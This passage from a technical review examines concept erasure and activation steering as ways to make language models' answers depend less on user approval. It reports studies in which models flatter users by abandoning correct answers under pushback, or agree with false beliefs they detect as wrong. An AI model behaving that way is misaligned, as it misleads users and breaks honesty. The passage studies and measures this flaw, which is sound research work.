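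But SPLINCE does not undo the reversal. In the worked example, LEACE turns the first coordinate into 0.75(x₁ − 1.1x₂), and SPLINCE turns it into 2.03(x₁ − 1.1x₂). SPLINCE restores the covariance with truth by scaling up the score that LEACE leaves. Scaling doesn't change the score's sign, so the model still accepts 70% of liked truths and 98% of disliked ones.

With more than two coordinates, LEACE and SPLINCE can lead to different answers, but they remove the same direction. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularization makes identical predictions after either eraser. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that retrained linear probes differed by at most 0.009 between the two erasers. The theorem also implies that SPLINCE must leave conditional leakage whenever the labels are associated, because it is designed to keep the linear signal for truth.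 In Pont and Garth's four datasets, SPLINCE's conditional leakage was within one point of LEACE's.

SPLINCE can help when nobody retrains the later layers, as is usual with language models. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured the odds of "he" against "she" as the next word. They wanted to erase gender stereotypes about professions but keep factual gender, as in "waitress". The table shows how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he" after they edited the last layer.

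| | Stereotype score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| With LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| With SPLINCE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| With LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| With SPLINCE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both erasers removed most of the effect of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE. However, the stereotype figures are now below 1, so stereotypically male professions slightly favor "she". The theorem would predict this if stereotype and fact went together in the fitting data, though the reversal is small. SPLINCE also increased the factual effect in the 7-billion-parameter model, to about five times its original size (78.17) when applied to the last nine layers.

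When Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on a different task, working out which of two people a pronoun refers to, it did worse as they applied it to more layers. They say it sometimes fails in middle layers, which is a serious limitation here because Lu and colleagues found their judgment axis in the middle of the network.

### Erasing approval within each truth value

He and colleagues instead change what the eraser targets. Their method, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), works as follows:

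1. Among true claims only, find the difference between the average hidden states of liked and disliked claims.
2. Do the same among false claims.
3. Remove both directions, using LEACE's formula for the smallest change.

The resulting single edit removes at most two directions. Fitting it requires truth and approval labels, but they aren't needed to apply it. After the edit, no linear probe can predict approval among claims with the same truth value in the fitting data. Approved claims can still score higher on average than disapproved ones, but only by the amount explained by a larger share of them being true.

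On the X-rays, TC-LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUROC by only 0.042 from its value on the unedited embeddings, to 0.865, while LEACE lowered it by 0.176. Collapsed lungs with a tube were again slightly easier to detect than those without one. Conditional leakage to the strongest attackers was about the same for both methods (0.767 with TC-LEACE and 0.771 with LEACE), partly because neither stops nonlinear attackers.

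Even linear attackers did no worse against TC-LEACE than against LEACE on new patients, probably because there was too little data to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions well. Only about 100 images showed a tube but no collapsed lung. When the researchers fitted both erasers on the same embeddings the attackers would see, linear attacks on TC-LEACE fell to chance within each diagnosis (0.50 and 0.48), while attacks on LEACE still reached 0.56 and 0.53.

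The benefit depends on the strength of the association. Among the third of face-attribute pairs with the strongest association, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss in comparisons across groups. It made almost no difference in the middle third. In the weakest third, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. The planned test over all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

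*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate eraser for each value of the retained label. Its system, which transmits images or speech, predicts the label from the unedited signal and then applies the matching eraser. Using this method to retain truth and erase approval would be partly circular, because approval already biases the unedited prediction of truth that selects the eraser. In the worked example, that prediction would select the wrong eraser for 16% of disliked truths and liked falsehoods.

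Before applying LEACE, Pont and Garth trained a small neural network to rearrange the representations so that erasing the concept would do less damage to the retained label. Worst-group accuracy after erasure was 74% for the birds instead of 14%, and 82% for the biographies instead of 59%. Conditional leakage fell in three of the datasets but stayed at 96 out of 100 for the biographies. They read the rearranged representations with newly trained probes, so it's unclear whether a language model's existing layers could use them.

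### Balancing the fitting data

The practical rule is to fit an approval eraser on equal numbers of liked truths, disliked truths, liked falsehoods and disliked falsehoods, or to weight the examples so that the four groups count equally. It isn't enough for half the claims to be true and half to be liked, because that was already so in the worked example and global erasure still reversed the bias.

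Balancing corrects the average difference between liked and disliked claims, but not differences that reverse between true and false claims, as in the earlier coin-flip model. TC-LEACE can remove both if there are enough examples of each kind of claim.

Disliked truths and liked falsehoods may be hard to collect, and giving more weight to a few examples doesn't make their average more precise. A rough formula from He and colleagues estimates how much of the approval signal remains after erasure because of estimation error. For hidden states with 4,096 equally informative dimensions and 1,000 true claims, half of them liked, the best possible linear probe could still separate liked from disliked claims among new true ones with an AUROC above 0.99. Real probes would do worse because they have to find the right direction, and real hidden states vary mainly along far fewer dimensions. Still,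 a few hundred examples per group may be too few to remove the approval signal reliably.

The editor also has to know which claims are true. If labelers tend to mark approved falsehoods as true, approval will still be associated with actual truth in a sample that looks balanced. The rule is therefore easiest to follow for settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth, and hardest for disputed claims, where approval is most likely to influence the labels.

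Nor can balancing help if only the verdict axis records approval, because erasing approval there also erases truth.

Even a successful edit will look incomplete when tested on unbalanced claims, because truth alone then helps predict approval. On the X-rays, the same kind of test made TC-LEACE appear to leak more than LEACE (0.857 against 0.804), although the two leaked about equally when the diagnosis was held fixed.

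## Whether editing makes answers depend less on approval

Several groups have edited running models and measured how the answers changed. They mostly shifted, reversed or suppressed something that seemed to carry the unwanted signal, instead of fitting an eraser such as LEACE. The best results show that an edit can weaken an unwanted influence without harming the judgment that the influence was distorting. But some of the largest drops in sycophancy come from tests that can't distinguish a model that ignores approval from one that disagrees more.

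### Where an edit enters the model

Anyone editing a model's representations has to choose a layer, a set of tokens, a component and an operation. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad used a narrow edit. They recorded the hidden state of the prompt's final token with and without a user's wrong suggestion, and averaged the difference over many questions. Then they added a multiple of that average difference at one layer, only to the final prompt token.

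They tried different layers and multiples and kept the pair that most improved the correct answer's score relative to the suggested one's. They allowed both positive and negative multiples because they didn't assume that subtracting the vector would help. But every suggestion in this search was wrong, so an edit that lowered the score of whatever option the user named would have done as well as one that made the model ignore the user.

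Other edits change every token of the prompt, so attention can't copy an unedited signal forward from earlier tokens. The choice of component also affects how much else the edit disturbs. An edit to the residual stream acts on the sum of everything earlier layers added, while an edit to one attention head's output leaves the other heads' outputs unchanged. An edit to a weight matrix is permanent and affects every token in every conversation.

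An editor can remove a component, reverse it, shift it by a fixed amount, or replace it with its value from another run, such as the same question under a different instruction. Replacement keeps the component within its normal range, so it gives a better estimate of how much the component contributes to the model's ordinary behavior.

Most tests of these edits measure only how often the model agrees with users' mistaken beliefs, and the "more reluctant" model described earlier did very well on that measure. Such tests can miss a drop in agreement with true statements, which has occurred in practice. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a direction meant to reduce sycophancy also reduced agreement with correct statements.

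### Reversing moral value to improve other ratings

An experiment in *Value Entanglement* comes closest so far to the decoupling that Lu and colleagues proposed. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya studied three kinds of "good": moral, grammatical and economic. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with an increasing number of grammatical errors. In a second set of 68 sentences, the same actions took place near an object at one of four price levels, such as a $25 Casio watch on a nurse's wrist. Morality therefore varied independently of both grammar and price. Human raters judged morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the two sets of ratings.

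Many models mixed up morality with grammar and price. When rating grammar from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about funding clean water. Its price ratings correlated at 0.73 with morality and only 0.2–0.3 with actual prices. Price ratings from a newer model, GPT-5.4 nano, also correlated with morality (0.46), but they tracked actual prices much better than Qwen's did (0.6). The hidden states of base models showed the same mixing, so training on human ratings can't be the only cause.

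To find a moral direction, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for 48 descriptions of bad actions from the average for 48 good ones. They then edited that direction at every token of one layer and asked the model for its ratings again. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Grammar ratings also moved closer to people's, and the pattern was similar in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-Small 24B. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as animal size, did not change. The 0.55 is probably somewhat inflated, because it is the highest result from many layers tested on the same sentences.

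The price ratings followed prices more closely. A general shift toward lower ratings can't explain this, because adding a constant to every rating leaves a correlation unchanged.

But the edit reversed the moral component by subtracting it twice, which the researchers call double ablation. Ordinary ablation, which subtracts it once, did not reliably change even the model's moral ratings, and the researchers aren't sure why.

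Reversing a signal is not the same as erasing it, as a simple model shows. Suppose that a price rating is P + cM, where P is the price and M is the morality of the scene, and that the two are independent and each have a variance of 1. The correlation between the rating and the price is then

1 / √(1 + c²).

With c = 2, the correlation is 0.45. Reversing all of the moral influence changes c to −2, which leaves the correlation at 0.45 but makes the model overprice objects in immoral scenes. If the edited direction carries only half of the moral influence, reversing it cancels the other half and raises the correlation to 1. Removing it would leave c = 1 and a correlation of 0.71.

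The direction seems to have carried only part of the influence. Reversing it lowered the correlation between Qwen's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. Reversing the whole moral signal would have made the correlation strongly negative, so some moral information must have reached the answer by another route, or later layers must have rebuilt it.

If so, the improvement came from a rough cancellation, and a stronger edit or a different model could produce the opposite bias. Correlation with price can't reveal this, since it is the same for c and −c. After reversing an approval direction, an editor would have to compare liked and disliked claims with the same truth value to see which way any remaining bias went.

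The experiment suits the problem because it varied the two qualities independently and scored the answers against an outside standard. But it did not test whether a model accepts true claims and rejects false ones, and none of its prompts included a user's opinion. Cho and colleagues also warn that suppressing morality is not an ideal solution, because it could harm a model's behavior in many other ways.

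### Steering attention heads under pushback

Genadi and colleagues tested whether an edit could stop a model from abandoning correct answers. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B answered questions about common misconceptions from the TruthfulQA dataset, and the user then replied with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" To reduce sycophancy, the researchers subtracted a multiple of a probe's weight vector from the outputs of the attention heads whose probes were most accurate.

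With the edit, Gemma abandoned 34.4% of its correct answers instead of 40.7%, and Llama abandoned 25.0% instead of 51.7%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, so readers can also use the reported accuracies to calculate how many wrong answers the models corrected.

| | Gemma, original | Gemma, edited | Llama, original | Llama, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 86 | 90 | 85 | 84 |
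| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 35 | 31 | 44 | 21 |
| First answer wrong | 78 | 74 | 79 | 80 |
| Wrong answers corrected after pushback | 19 | 29 | 20 | 18 |

After the edit, Llama gave up half as many correct answers as before but corrected almost as many wrong ones. If the edit had only made the model stubborn, both numbers should have fallen. This is the best evidence in these experiments that an edit can make answers depend less on a user's disapproval without making the model stick to its first answer.

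In Gemma, the edit saved only four correct answers, which could easily be chance. Corrections of wrong answers rose more, from 19 to 29. If that increase holds up, it is an improvement in accuracy, but resistance to pressure doesn't explain it.

As a control, adding random vectors to Llama's heads lowered the rate of abandoned answers to 42.7%, so disturbing the model accounts for some of the effect. A system prompt telling the model to stay truthful lowered it to 37.5%. In Gemma, random vectors raised the rate to 45.1% and the prompt made no difference.

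The edited models could still sound deferential. When asked whether *T. rex* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans, the original Gemma first gave the correct answer, humans, but apologized and switched to *Stegosaurus* when challenged. The edited Gemma apologized just as effusively but repeated the correct answer. In another reply, an edited model wrongly said that most Greek and Roman statues had a whitish, natural finish, when they were painted.

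The choice of which component to steer made a large difference. Steering the residual stream left the rates at 41.2% in Gemma and 44.2% in Llama, and steering the feed-forward layers left them at 43.9% and 44.4%. None of these results is clearly better than the result of adding random vectors. Steering four feed-forward layers at once also lowered the accuracy of Llama's first answers from 51.8% to 41.5%.

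Steering the heads helped less on other question sets. In Gemma, the rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of school science questions. In Llama, it fell from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC. The system prompt did about as well as steering for Llama on MMLU.

Genadi and colleagues also steered Gemma along a "truthful" direction from earlier work. This made both the first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often the model gave in to pushback. Steering along the sycophancy direction made the model give in less often, with little effect on accuracy in that comparison. Within individual heads, the two directions had an average cosine of −0.22, and they shared about a third of their top 32 heads. Making a model more truthful in general may therefore do little to reduce its dependence on approval.

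Because the user always expresses doubt, the experiment tests only whether the model keeps true answers and drops false ones when the user disapproves of them. An edit could pass this test and still leave the model too ready to accept a falsehood that the user endorses.

### Heads that a model needs in order to disagree

Silencing attention heads that respond to a user's mistake can make sycophancy much worse. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) gave models prompts in which a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" Pandey ranked each model's heads by how much their output differed between wrong and right proposals, and separately by how much it differed between false and true statements presented without a user's opinion. Across twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the top-ranked heads in the two rankings overlapped by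 40–87%.

In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 208 attention heads ranked near the top on both measures. Setting their output to zero raised agreement with users' false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on isolated statements went from 69% to 70%. The model could still judge isolated claims, but it had largely stopped using that ability to contradict the user. Pandey concludes that sycophantic models detect the user's error and agree anyway.

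Removing what Pandey calls the sycophancy direction from the residual stream had a similar effect. Agreement with false beliefs rose from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B and from 3.5% to about 30.5% in Llama-3.3-70B.

The direction's name is misleading for anyone editing the model. The direction is the average difference between prompts with a wrong proposal and prompts with a right one, and the user endorses the proposal in both. Only the proposal's truth varies, so the direction is a truth direction for claims the user endorses. Removing it takes away the model's basis for disagreeing. Pandey's data fit this reading, because the direction resembled the one for isolated false statements, with cosines of 0.44 to 0.73 in six models. It also raised the scores of words like "none" and "neither" and lowered those of words like "yup" and "agreed", which suggests a link to the assent axis that Lu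 and colleagues found.

Silencing the heads affects models differently. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered agreement with false beliefs from 100% to 39%. Accuracy on isolated statements stayed at 50%, but that is no better than guessing, so it can't show that the model kept its ability to judge them. The model may have been agreeing with everything before the edit, and the edit may only have made it say "no" more often. Unless agreement with true beliefs stayed high, the result shows only a shift toward disagreement.

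Silencing attention heads in a large model can also fail to reduce agreement. When Pandey replaced the output of 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their average output, agreement rose by 3.5 points, which was indistinguishable from the effect of doing the same to random heads. Other heads probably carried the same information.

Editing a whole head is also imprecise, because one head can carry several signals. The heads that responded to factual errors also responded to opinions on matters with no right answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but the two signals lay along nearly perpendicular directions (cosine below 0.14). Steering along one direction within a head can in principle leave the other signal unchanged.

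### Shrinking part of a weight matrix

The largest reported reductions in sycophancy come from a permanent edit to one feed-forward layer. Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, tested eleven open chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The method starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of a matrix takes the input's component along one direction v, multiplies it by s and outputs the result along another direction u. The dominant parts are those with the largest s. In ten of the eleven models, shrinking the dominant part of a single matrix lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and shrinking it more lowered sycophancy more. Amplifying the same part raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs.

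The edit failed only on Mistral-7B-v0.3. Noël had predicted this from the model's weights, in which no single part of the matrix stands out enough. Noël's companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, uses the same kind of measurement to choose the layer and limit the strength of the edit. Strong compression damages other capabilities, but in Gemma-4-E2B-it, a small model from Google, a suitable amount lowered sycophancy and improved reasoning.

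This is good evidence that the matrix affects sycophancy, but weaker evidence that the edit removes the influence of approval. The method uses no examples of liked and disliked claims, so it doesn't separate approval from whatever else the dominant part of the matrix affects.

The measure is also a forced choice on questions where the user is wrong, so a model that had learned to oppose users would score as well as one that ignored them. A reduction of 77 points could therefore come from a strong shift toward disagreement. A test in which half of the users are right would distinguish opposing users from ignoring them.

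### When no usable direction turns up

Some attempts to find a direction to edit have failed. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged Qwen2.5-1.5B's and Llama-3.2-1B's answers to trivia questions. The models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of conversations, respectively. When their first answer was wrong, the same pushback led them to the correct one only about 13% of the time.

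The researchers then looked for a direction in the hidden state just before the second answer that would predict whether the model would give in. For each question, they compared conversations in which the model gave in with ones in which it did not, and averaged the differences. They had decided in advance to try ablation only if the direction reached an AUROC of 0.70 on questions left out of the fitting.

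An early version with 52 conversations had an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to find the direction, but only 0.53 on held-out questions. With more data, the best layers reached 0.582 in Qwen and 0.548 in Llama. Qwen's score was barely above the threshold for beating shuffled labels, and Llama's was below it. The same procedure had an AUROC of 1.000 when detecting whether the prompt contained any pushback, so it could find a direction when a strong one existed.

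Since no direction passed, Aamir and Bin Adil never ran the ablation. Their result doesn't show that an edit would have failed, because directions that are hard to read from a model's activations can sometimes still steer it well. The result also covers only two very small models, one token position and fewer than 50 matched questions per model. Genadi and colleagues' probes were much more accurate, but they seem to have had access to the model's second reply, where an apology often shows that the model has given in.

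In the study, Qwen gave in most often to a plain "Are you sure?" (49.7%, against 37.7% when the user said the answer was upsetting), while Llama gave in more often to the upset user (52.4%, against 37.8% for "Are you sure?"). An edit that works against one kind of pushback in one model may therefore not work against another kind or in another model.

Automated grading can also mislead. If the correct answer is Mars, a program that only searches for that word would mark "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct. This kind of grading missed 18 to 24 percentage points of capitulation, an error large enough to hide or mimic the effect of many edits.

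### How much of sycophancy one direction accounts for

A direction that steers a model well may still carry only a minor part of the signal behind its ordinary behavior. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave the model pairs of instructions, one asking for sycophantic answers and one for non-sycophantic answers, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

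Steering every token of the prompt at layer 15 closed 54.5% of the gap between the two instructions, steering at layer 20 while the model wrote its answer closed 21.0%, and doing both closed 74.9%. This shows that one edit can leave open much of the gap that another closes. It doesn't show that editing the prompt is generally better, because the two edits also used different directions and layers.

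These edits pushed the hidden state by twice the normal difference between the two instructions. To find out how much the layer-20 direction contributes normally, the researchers replaced the hidden state's component along it with the value from the matching non-sycophantic run:

h → h⁺ + v(v·(h⁻ − h⁺)),

where v is the direction with length one, and h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states under the sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions. This removed 29.7% of the model's shift in preference toward a sycophantic answer. Replacing everything except that component removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole hidden state removed 80.8%.

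So most of the difference lay outside the direction, although steering strongly along it cut the sycophancy score by slightly more than half (from 80.2 to 38.7 on 64 questions). Strong steering may work partly by pushing one component far enough to offset others that the edit leaves unchanged. Refusal of harmful requests looked much simpler in the same model. After the researchers disrupted the computation behind refusal, restoring a single component recovered 94% of the lost refusal signal.

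The sycophancy here came from an instruction rather than a user's opinion, and the scores counted flattery as well as agreement. The experiment therefore shows that edits can make a model less eager to please, but gives no evidence about whether its answers became more truthful.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports an even sharper contrast between adding and removing directions. Injecting a few directions into neutral runs reproduced 86% to 98% of the behavioral shift for two kinds of sycophancy, but removing the same directions from sycophantic runs changed behavior by less than 7%. The model probably represents sycophancy redundantly, so the remaining copies are enough to produce it. This is a serious problem for plans to erase approval by deleting the directions that steer it best.

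A direction named for one trait can also capture others. Steering toward a "compliance" direction, derived from stories about approval-seeking and people-pleasing, raises the share of sycophantic replies from about 20% to 80% in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and from about 17% to 62% in Gemma 3 27B. But this direction overlaps with a positive-emotion direction, derived from stories about happy, loving and proud characters. Once the overlap is subtracted, adding the compliance direction lowers sycophancy, though only to about 18% in Qwen, which is close to the rate without steering. The positive-emotion direction still raises sycophancy after the compliance part is removed.

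Subtracting the whole compliance direction would therefore get most of its benefit from suppressing something closer to warmth. The rest of that direction looks like a better target, because adding it leaves replies warm. But these tests use delusions, bad business ideas and other claims that a model should question, so even a larger drop would not show whether the model depended less on approval or was only more willing to disagree.

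## Nonlinear leakage and the return of erased information

Linear erasers such as LEACE give liked and disliked claims the same average hidden state. The rest of a language model isn't linear, so later layers may still pick up other differences between the two groups. They may also get the same information from another direction or token. Either would help explain why deleting a direction that steers sycophancy well often changes so little.

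### Equal averages, different spreads

Suppose that after an edit, only one coordinate h still differs between liked and disliked claims. It is −2 or 2 for liked claims and −1 or 1 for disliked ones, with both signs equally common. Both groups average zero, so a logistic probe on h gives the same output for every claim, and ranking claims by h has an AUROC of 0.5. But h² is 4 for every liked claim and 1 for every disliked one, so a probe on h² classifies every claim correctly.

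A language model can do much the same thing. A feed-forward layer with the common ReLU activation needs only two units to compute

|h| = max(0, h) + max(0, −h),

and its output then carries approval in a form that any linear step can read.

Matching the variances of the two groups as well as their means can still leave approval detectable. Suppose h is −1 or 1 with equal probability for liked claims. For disliked claims, it is 0 three-quarters of the time, and −2 and 2 each occur one time in eight. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a linear probe on h² fails too, but a probe that checks whether |h| = 1 still identifies every liked claim. To stop every probe, an eraser has to make the two distributions identical.

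### Erasers that match whole distributions

One family of methods computes many nonlinear features of each hidden state and removes the concept from those features. Obliviator (Akbari and colleagues, 2025), for example, trains an encoder to reduce a kernel-based measure of the dependence between the vectors and the concept, then removes the features that best predict the concept, and repeats. The output may have fewer coordinates than the original hidden state, which makes it hard to put back into a running model.

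Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, match the distributions more directly. Their method, LEOPARD, looks for an orthogonal projection after which the two groups overlap completely. It measures the remaining difference by the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are two projected states from one group, y and y′ are two from the other, and k is a similarity score that falls from 1 toward 0 as two vectors move apart. The result is zero if vectors are no more similar within groups than across them. With the Gaussian kernel that LEOPARD uses, this happens only when the two groups have identical distributions. In practice, LEOPARD works better when LEACE first removes the difference in means.

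The method can also remove useful information. In one test on biographies, small neural networks identified the subject's gender from BERT's vectors 99.4% of the time and the profession 80.0% of the time. When LEOPARD kept 150 of the 768 dimensions, these figures fell to 55.9% and 65.5%. With 50 dimensions, both were 54.1%. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. On similar data, R-LACE had prevented linear probes from identifying gender by removing a single direction, with almost no loss of accuracy on profession.

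*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) presents a method that isn't restricted to projections. The method trains an encoder that turns a hidden state x into an erased vector z, and a decoder that tries to rebuild x from z and the concept label c. The training loss penalizes errors in the rebuilt state and statistical dependence between z and c. Since the decoder receives the label separately, z doesn't need to contain it. On BERT's vectors for biographies, the method kept accuracy on profession at about 74% with accuracy on gender at about 56%. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator's accuracy on profession was about 61%, even though it used profession labels.

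Simai and colleagues also prove that if z is independent of c and the decoder rebuilds every state exactly, z retains as much information as any deterministic eraser could without revealing the concept. But they assume that everything else in the hidden state is independent of the concept. This assumption fails if liked claims are mostly true, because truth is then correlated with approval. Training on finite data also doesn't guarantee exact reconstruction or independence.

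They tested a version of the method in a running model, but used it to steer the model rather than to erase a concept. They added the difference between the decoder's outputs for "non-toxic" and "toxic" to the original hidden state, because replacing whole hidden states would have let reconstruction errors build up as the model wrote. This lowered the toxicity of Qwen2.5-7B's text from 0.163 to 0.074 with a modest loss of fluency. The result doesn't show that the eraser works inside a model, because the original hidden state was still present, along with any information it contained about toxicity.

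### How MANCE works

A large edit can produce a hidden state unlike any the model normally computes and damage other information. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try to avoid this by moving each state only in directions in which similar, unedited states vary. They assume that natural hidden states lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For sycophancy, they measured 34 to 53 dimensions.

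MANCE starts with a set of stored hidden states labeled for the concept, and edits them over 60 rounds:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept from the current states. MANCE trains a new one every eight rounds, because each set of edits may leave a signal that the previous network didn't use.
2. For each state x, find its nearest neighbors among the original, unedited states. Principal component analysis on these neighbors gives the main directions in which they vary, and these approximate the surface near x.
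3. Calculate the gradient of the network's output at x, which is the direction that changes the prediction fastest. Keep only the part of it that lies along the directions from step 2, and give more weight to those in which the neighbors vary more. Scale the result to length one and call it u.
4. Replace x with x − λ(u·x)u, choosing λ so that x moves by no more than a tenth of its average distance to its neighbors.

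If λ were 1, step 4 would be ordinary directional ablation. In the experiments λ averaged about 29, so a typical step pushes the component far past zero and reverses its sign. MANCE is better understood as pushing each state a short, fixed distance than as deleting something from it.

The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE to equalize the groups' averages. It then applies CovMatch, which projects out the two directions along which the groups' covariance matrices differ most. In the first one-coordinate example, CovMatch would delete h.

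### Leakage in 39 settings

Avitan and colleagues tested the erasers on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, using hidden states from the middle layer. They erased three concepts: sycophancy, the gender of a biography's subject, and the safety of an answer. They also measured accuracy on a control concept that each edit was supposed to preserve, which was the preferred answer for sycophancy, profession for gender, and helpfulness for safety.

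The table shows average leakage, which is how many percentage points more accurate a newly trained neural probe was than always guessing the more common label. Each column sets a limit on how far accuracy on the control concept could fall. The number in brackets is how many of the 39 settings had a result for the eraser within that limit, and the average includes only those settings.

| Eraser | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
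|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) | 18.6 (39) | 18.6 (39) |
| LEACE + CovMatch | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (38) | 8.9 (38) | 8.9 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.8 (39) | 13.7 (39) | 13.6 (39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) | 4.0 (39) | 2.7 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) | 0.0 (38) | 0.0 (39) |

Nonlinear leakage is common after linear erasure. LEACE and INLP leave a lot of it even with a high limit on damage, while MANCE++ seems to remove nearly all of it.

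The paper reports Obliviator's results inconsistently. Another of its tables shows Obliviator meeting the one-point limit in only 13 settings and leaving no leakage in them. The results for individual models fit the version above, because in some of them Obliviator met the limit but still left plenty of information. For gender in Mistral-7B, it left 24.6 points of leakage, while MANCE++ had no result within the limit.

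The comparison also favors methods that work in rounds, because the researchers measured their leakage on the test data at every step and reported the lowest value. LEACE produces only one result, whereas MANCE++ produces up to 60, and a probe needs to do badly on only one of them for the reported leakage to be low.

AmbCE++ replaces MANCE's steps with unrestricted ones to test whether following the surface matters. It left 6 to 10 points of leakage and met the limits in fewer settings. But AmbCE++ also uses the same λ for every state and has no cap on the distance moved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of following the surface.

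Erasing a concept is still harder when it is strongly associated with the control concepts. In a separate test on photographs of faces, MANCE++ removed all detectable information about whether the person was male when the controls were unrelated features, such as narrow eyes. When the controls included lipstick and heavy makeup, it left 37 points of leakage at the three-point limit, the same as LEACE. Erasing approval while preserving truth could run into the same problem.

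### Whether linear methods solve sycophancy

Avitan and colleagues write that linear erasure already solves sycophancy, so MANCE has nothing to add. Some of their individual models show more than 30 points of leakage, which seems to contradict this, but different columns in their results describe different erasers. Here are four of the models at the three-point limit.

| Model | LEACE | LEACE + CovMatch | INLP | AmbCE++ | MANCE++ |
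|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 37.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 36.7 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | none within limit | 0.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 14.3 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 18.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | none within limit | −0.1 |

LEACE alone doesn't solve the problem, since probes still detected sycophancy afterward in nine of the 13 models, by 6 to 37 points. The claim fits the combination of LEACE and CovMatch much better. Both are linear edits, although CovMatch targets a difference in spread that linear probes can't detect. INLP also did well in most models, but not in Gemma-2-27B.

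However, the zeros for LEACE + CovMatch are suspect. AmbCE++ further edits the vectors that LEACE and CovMatch produce. It edits the test vectors without using their labels, so it can't add information about sycophancy. Yet in Mistral-7B, one probe detected no leakage after LEACE + CovMatch, while another detected 36.7 points after AmbCE++. In Gemma-2-9B, measured leakage likewise rose from 0.0 to 22.1 points. Unless the table contains an error, the information was still present after LEACE + CovMatch, and the first probe in each model failed to detect it.

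Poor training is a likely cause, because in these cases the probe's accuracy exactly equals the share of the more common label, as it would if the probe always predicted that label. Each probe had at most 200 training steps and stopped early if it wasn't improving, so some may never have learned to do anything else. If so, the zeros for MANCE++ are also weaker evidence than they look, especially since the researchers picked the best of many steps.

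These results don't show whether the edits would make a model less sycophantic. The researchers trained probes on edited stored vectors but never passed those vectors back through the models to see how the models' answers changed. Using MANCE in a live model would also be slow, because each new hidden state needs its own neighbor search.

### When a later layer recovers the concept

A concept that no linear probe can read at one layer may become readable by a linear probe at the next. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) observed this in AION-1, a transformer trained on data about galaxies. They studied how it predicts redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance. One of the properties it uses is spatial extent, or how spread out the galaxy looks.

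The researchers used LEACE to erase spatial extent from the output of the first of the model's 12 blocks, averaged over tokens. They scored linear probes by R², the share of the variation that a probe predicts:

| Where the probe read the hidden states | Without erasure | With erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the first block | 0.903 | 0 |
| After the second block's attention step | 0.912 | 0.909 |

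A single attention step made spatial extent almost as readable as it was before erasure. Attention can only recombine what reaches it, so the information must have survived in a form that the first probe couldn't read. This may be partly because LEACE removed spatial extent from the plain average over the tokens, while attention weights some tokens more than others. A weighted average can differ between large and small galaxies even when the plain one doesn't.

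The erasure still had a lasting effect. At the end of the model, a linear probe's R² for redshift fell from 0.918 to 0.865, while a control eraser fitted to shuffled labels lowered it by only 0.011. So the recovered signal didn't fully replace the original, even though a probe could read it nearly as well. Similarly, if a probe finds approval again in a layer after an approval eraser, the edit may still have affected the answer.

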